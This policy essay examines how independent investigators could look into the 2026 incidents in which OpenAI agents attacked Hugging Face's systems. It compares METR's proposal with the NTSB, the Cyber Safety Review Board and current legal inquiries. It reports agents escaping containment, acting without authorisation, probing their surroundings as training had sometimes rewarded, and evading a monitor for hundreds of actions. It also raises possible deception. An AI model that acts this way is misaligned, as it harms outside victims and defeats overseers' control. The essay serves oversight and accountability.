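An investigator could check most of a developer's account if they had the power to secure records early, question staff under oath and publish without the developer's approval. No inquiry into the causes of the 2026 incidents is known to have all three powers. Enforcement agencies can compel evidence, but they mainly investigate whether a company broke the law. Researchers who study why agents misbehave still depend on companies for access.

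### What METR wants investigators to answer

On 28 July, METR published its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least to review them in depth.

As The Decoder summarises them, METR's questions about behaviour include which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also ask about causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

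Logs can show much of what a model did, but less of why it did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason. It adds that researchers who have looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. One such explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that OpenAI's research model had been given impossible tasks, and an investigator with the power to rerun the model could test this by giving it solvable ones. If the model then stopped attacking outside systems, the impossible tasks would be much of the cause, but if it carried on, a better test would not fix the problem.

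METR says that investigators would need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts, or use the original software environments to reconstruct the incident;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents happened during training.

Searching the training data would let outsiders check OpenAI's admission that training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. "Sometimes" could mean a few dozen runs or many thousands. For an even more thorough inquiry, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. These tests would probably give the best evidence about causes, but they could be very expensive because they require repeating some of the training.

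METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Its own six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind.

These questions are nearly all about the model. METR wants to interview staff, but The Decoder's list includes no questions about why employees ignored a warning or who approved a restart. An air crash investigator would ask about both, because a manager's decision can cause a crash as well as a faulty part. A full account of the July intrusion would need answers to METR's questions about training and to an accident investigator's questions about management.

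### How other investigators get their evidence

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It relies on recommendations because it cannot fine anyone or change safety rules. Like METR at OpenAI, it needs help from the companies it investigates, because they understand their own equipment best. Airlines and manufacturers lend it technical staff, but may not send lawyers in that role. They can propose findings but have no say over the final text.

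The Cyber Safety Review Board was a closer match for an AI incident. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it brought officials and private security experts together to review major cyberattacks. It had no power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for limited subpoena power, but Congress had not granted it when the department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. At the time, the board was reviewing Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

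Even without that power, the board once got a company to correct its public account of an incident. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key, then told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate. Microsoft corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board's report called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. This is good evidence that a voluntary inquiry can be tough, though Microsoft had an unusually strong reason to cooperate because the US government was both a victim and a major customer.

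Aviation's confidential reporting system is useful for finding problems that nobody is investigating yet. NASA's analysts can call the person who sent a report to ask for details, but they do not inspect the aircraft or question the airline.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Aviation's confidential system | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the inquiry | The agency, under a legal duty for aviation accidents | The President or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody; a pilot or other worker sends a report | OpenAI, by invitation |
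| Who sets the scope | The agency | The government and the board | The person reporting | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Who preserves the evidence | The operator, until the agency takes custody | The companies, with no special duty to the board | NASA keeps the report without names | OpenAI |
| Can it question staff? | Yes, under subpoena if necessary | Only if they agree | Only the person reporting, if willing | Only staff whom OpenAI made available |
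| Who controls publication | The agency, within limits on recordings and trade secrets | The government | NASA | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The aviation regulator | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models |

The NTSB has strong powers in the areas where the arrangement at OpenAI was weakest. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's report asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and suggested that legislation should require both once an incident reaches a set level of severity. Under such a law, a company could no longer decide whether an inquiry takes place or limit its questions to a single week.

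### Evidence that an AI investigator would need

The most urgent power may be to make companies preserve evidence, because they can destroy records while trying to stop an attack. OpenAI's responders were right to take the package server offline, but when they rebuilt it in early July, they also cleared the agents' first message board. The outside investigators later saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. US aviation rules require an operator to preserve wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes custody, with exceptions for rescuing people and protecting the public. A similar rule for agents could require a developer to copy a compromised server before rebuilding it.

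The duty should cover models too. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model after the incident. Encryption suggests the company kept a copy, so it may still be possible to run the model under close supervision. If a developer deleted a model, nobody could repeat the test on it.

An investigator would also need records from organisations other than the developer. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI's agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Those agencies and the cloud companies whose machines the agents used should have their own server logs. Even if agents had falsified their transcripts at OpenAI, they would have found it much harder to change all of these records too.

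The power to question staff matters most for decisions that left few traces, but subpoenas can't recover a record that nobody made. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, and the NTSB wanted to know who had removed and refitted it at the factory. Boeing said it had no record of the work and had recorded over its security video. An AI company could also have no written reason for letting a test continue after an alert. A law that lets investigators ask for such reasons should also require developers to write them down.

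The investigator's control of publication needs some limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Crash investigators have a comparable problem with cockpit recordings, which can contain a crew's last words. US law generally bars the NTSB from releasing the recordings but lets it publish the relevant parts of a written transcript. An investigator of AI incidents could similarly publish the passages of an agent's reasoning that support its findings and keep the rest confidential. The important difference from the August report is that the investigator would choose the passages.

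### Official inquiries into the 2026 incidents

Several public bodies are looking into the incidents, and some have much stronger powers than METR had. The inquiry by California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, appears to have gone furthest. His office opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October. The office can demand documents and sworn testimony before it brings a case, and it can ask a court to enforce its demands. OpenAI told CBS News it looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued on 16 November, which allows each side to demand evidence from the other.

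The subpoena covers more than the Hugging Face intrusion. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. This wider scope helps explain how the state learned that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The outside investigators could not have produced that figure because their agreement with OpenAI covered only one incident.

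The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is examining several developers at once. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that a senior official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and said it concerned potential dangers to consumers. The commission can compel companies to produce documents, answer written questions and testify. Because its inquiry covers several developers, it could compare how they responded to similar alerts, or notice that several incidents involved the same contractor. It had announced no findings when the official spoke. California announced its subpoena a day later, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Singh adds that Iowa's attorney general is leading a group of 15 states that want information from OpenAI about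 the intrusion.

Senator Josh Hawley has come closest to asking the questions that METR could not ask. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, with answers due by 1 October. His letter was about a planned investigation by a Senate subcommittee, and in it he also raised the company's reported failure to act on what it had discovered. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but a letter is only a request. OpenAI had already refused to answer Representative Pat Ryan's question about similar cases.

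Another letter to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases (2026), asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. It also asked for a list, by 24 September, of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. A truthful answer would help outsiders judge the August investigation, but the letter gives no one the power to check it.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through technical means that include source code. This power would be especially useful here because the Commission's experts could, in principle, repeat the experiment that the outside investigators were unable to run. The dispute over whether the Act covers the unreleased research model would arise again, but OpenAI could hardly object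 to an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on that ground.

### Why liability is a different question

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", and that the California Department of Justice would determine whether this was such a case.

A liability inquiry has to establish whether a particular company broke a particular law. For a public nuisance claim, California may need to prove that OpenAI's conduct created an unreasonable risk to the public, but it may not have to prove which training run taught the agents to look for message boards. Once the state has enough evidence to win or settle, its lawyers have little reason to pay for an ablation test. Other developers need to know about a dangerous training method now, but a trial could take years and a settlement could leave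 much of the evidence confidential.

The state's case could still reveal a good deal about causes. Its lawyers can question the on-call staff under oath, and will probably ask what the staff understood on 27 June to show that OpenAI was careless. But OpenAI's lawyers will prepare the staff to answer narrowly, and the company has little reason to volunteer a weakness the state has not found.

Some campaigners asked for a federal inquiry into causes instead. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked for independent auditors to help establish how the breach occurred. Such an inquiry is a better way to learn from the incident than the lawsuits, and it can run alongside them. After an air crash, the NTSB can investigate the cause while the victims' families sue the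 airline.

### Could evaluators and auditors do the job?

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. Their main job is to assess current risks, but they would already be at the company when something went wrong. They might also know which logs exist and whom to ask, which METR's team spent much of its six days at OpenAI learning.

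Anthropic has given the more detailed terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, practices and incidents, so the arrangement can cover an incident after it has happened. Anthropic cannot block publication and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, model architecture details and information covered by lawyer-client privilege. METR can describe the type of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

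These terms are much better than those of the August investigation at OpenAI, but the exception for legal privilege could cause problems after a serious incident. If Anthropic hired outside experts through its lawyers, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, it could ask METR to remove the experts' conclusions, which might be the most useful evidence about what went wrong. An agreement could prevent this by excluding technical findings about an incident from the privilege exception, although Anthropic's lawyers would probably object.

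Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, whereas six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time trying to keep up with the volume of internal documents. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, which seems right. Unlike bank examiners, who are there by law, METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

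METR cannot easily send more people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising. A legal right to investigate would not solve this shortage, because investigations need people who can read the transcripts and understand how the model was trained. A public investigator would compete for the same few people, and developers can usually pay them more.

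Large consulting firms have more staff but are less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture looks like a poor choice to investigate an incident at Anthropic. A public body could solve this by charging developers a fee and choosing the investigators itself.

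OpenAI has tried embedded evaluation on a smaller scale, in the test of its monitoring system that METR and Redwood reported in October. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

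The pilot examined the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, so it covered roughly the system in place during the intrusion. But finding weaknesses in that system does not establish why it failed on a particular day. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. The pilot also ended two weeks before the August investigation appeared, so it does not show whether OpenAI would give researchers the same access after they published something embarrassing.

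The White House accord of 29 September commits the companies that signed it to using external auditors. Auditors could in theory look back at an incident, but the accord's emphasis on "robust internal controls" suggests that audits would be routine checks of procedures. An auditor who found that OpenAI had a good escalation plan might never ask why people had not followed it in June. The accord is also voluntary, so it would give an auditor no legal remedy if a company refused to hand over its logs.

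California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern who does the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A certifier could reasonably investigate an incident before deciding whether to withdraw its certificate, but its power to investigate would depend on the rules the state had approved for it. It might also be reluctant to conclude that it had certified a dangerous model. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register could help a developer or regulator find a suitable investigator, but the bill would not require any developer to admit one.

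Illinois's SB 315 introduces outside audits from 2028. After an incident, such an audit could be most useful for comparing the company's conduct with its own safety plan. But an audit on a fixed schedule could begin many months after the incident, and the logs might be gone by then unless a separate rule required the company to keep the evidence.

Of these arrangements, METR's at Anthropic is the best suited to investigating an incident. But no other company has one like it, and Anthropic can end it. Some members of Congress want an arrangement that companies could not withdraw from. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Representative Suhas Subramanyam as saying he could not be sure the Hugging Face intrusion was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was voluntary. He has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan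 bill that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

### Would compulsion make people less candid?

The main argument against compulsory investigations is that people will say less. An engineer who talks freely to METR today might ask for a lawyer if a government investigator called, and a company might stop writing down its doubts. Both risks are real, and aviation provides some evidence of them.

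The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines and pilots, launched the confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Within a year it handed the reports to NASA, because it expected pilots to be more open with an agency that could not punish them. The millions of reports since then suggest that it was right, though confidentiality may not be the only reason for the candour. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can often avoid a penalty for it.

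The same concern arose in the Boeing case, where the investigation was compulsory. The NTSB pressed Boeing for the names of the workers who might have handled the panel. In March 2024 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that attention to individual workers might discourage them from talking to investigators, and that she had instructed her staff to protect their identities. She already had subpoena power, but evidently did not think it would be enough to get a full account.

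Compulsion may reduce candour less at AI developers. The voluntary investigation at OpenAI did not cover the staff's decisions, so compulsion could hardly have left the public with less information about them. The investigators were also still under pressure to be tactful. They admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their judgements, a concern that an investigator with a legal right to return would not have.

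US aviation law also offers a way to reduce the conflict. Nobody may use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so the board can state a probable cause without deciding who pays. A victim's lawyers can still use investigators' factual reports in court, obtain maintenance records and question witnesses themselves. In the Hugging Face case, a similar rule could keep the investigators' conclusions about the cause out of court, along with any statement an engineer gave them. California could still obtain the 27 June alert, staff messages about it and the agents' transcripts.

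Such a rule would need limits, because a company could otherwise hand its most damaging documents to the investigator and claim that they were now protected. The protection should cover only what people say or write for the investigation, and leave courts' access to existing records unchanged. It should not cover lying to investigators or destroying evidence. The protections in aviation's confidential system similarly exclude accidents and crimes.

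Even under a well-drafted rule, a victim such as Hugging Face might have to pay its own experts to repeat a public investigator's analysis, and a smaller victim, such as the Modal customer, might not be able to afford that. Publishing the factual evidence in full would reduce the cost. The protection would also do little for an engineer who fears losing a job or valuable shares more than being sued, so it would need to come with rules against retaliation.
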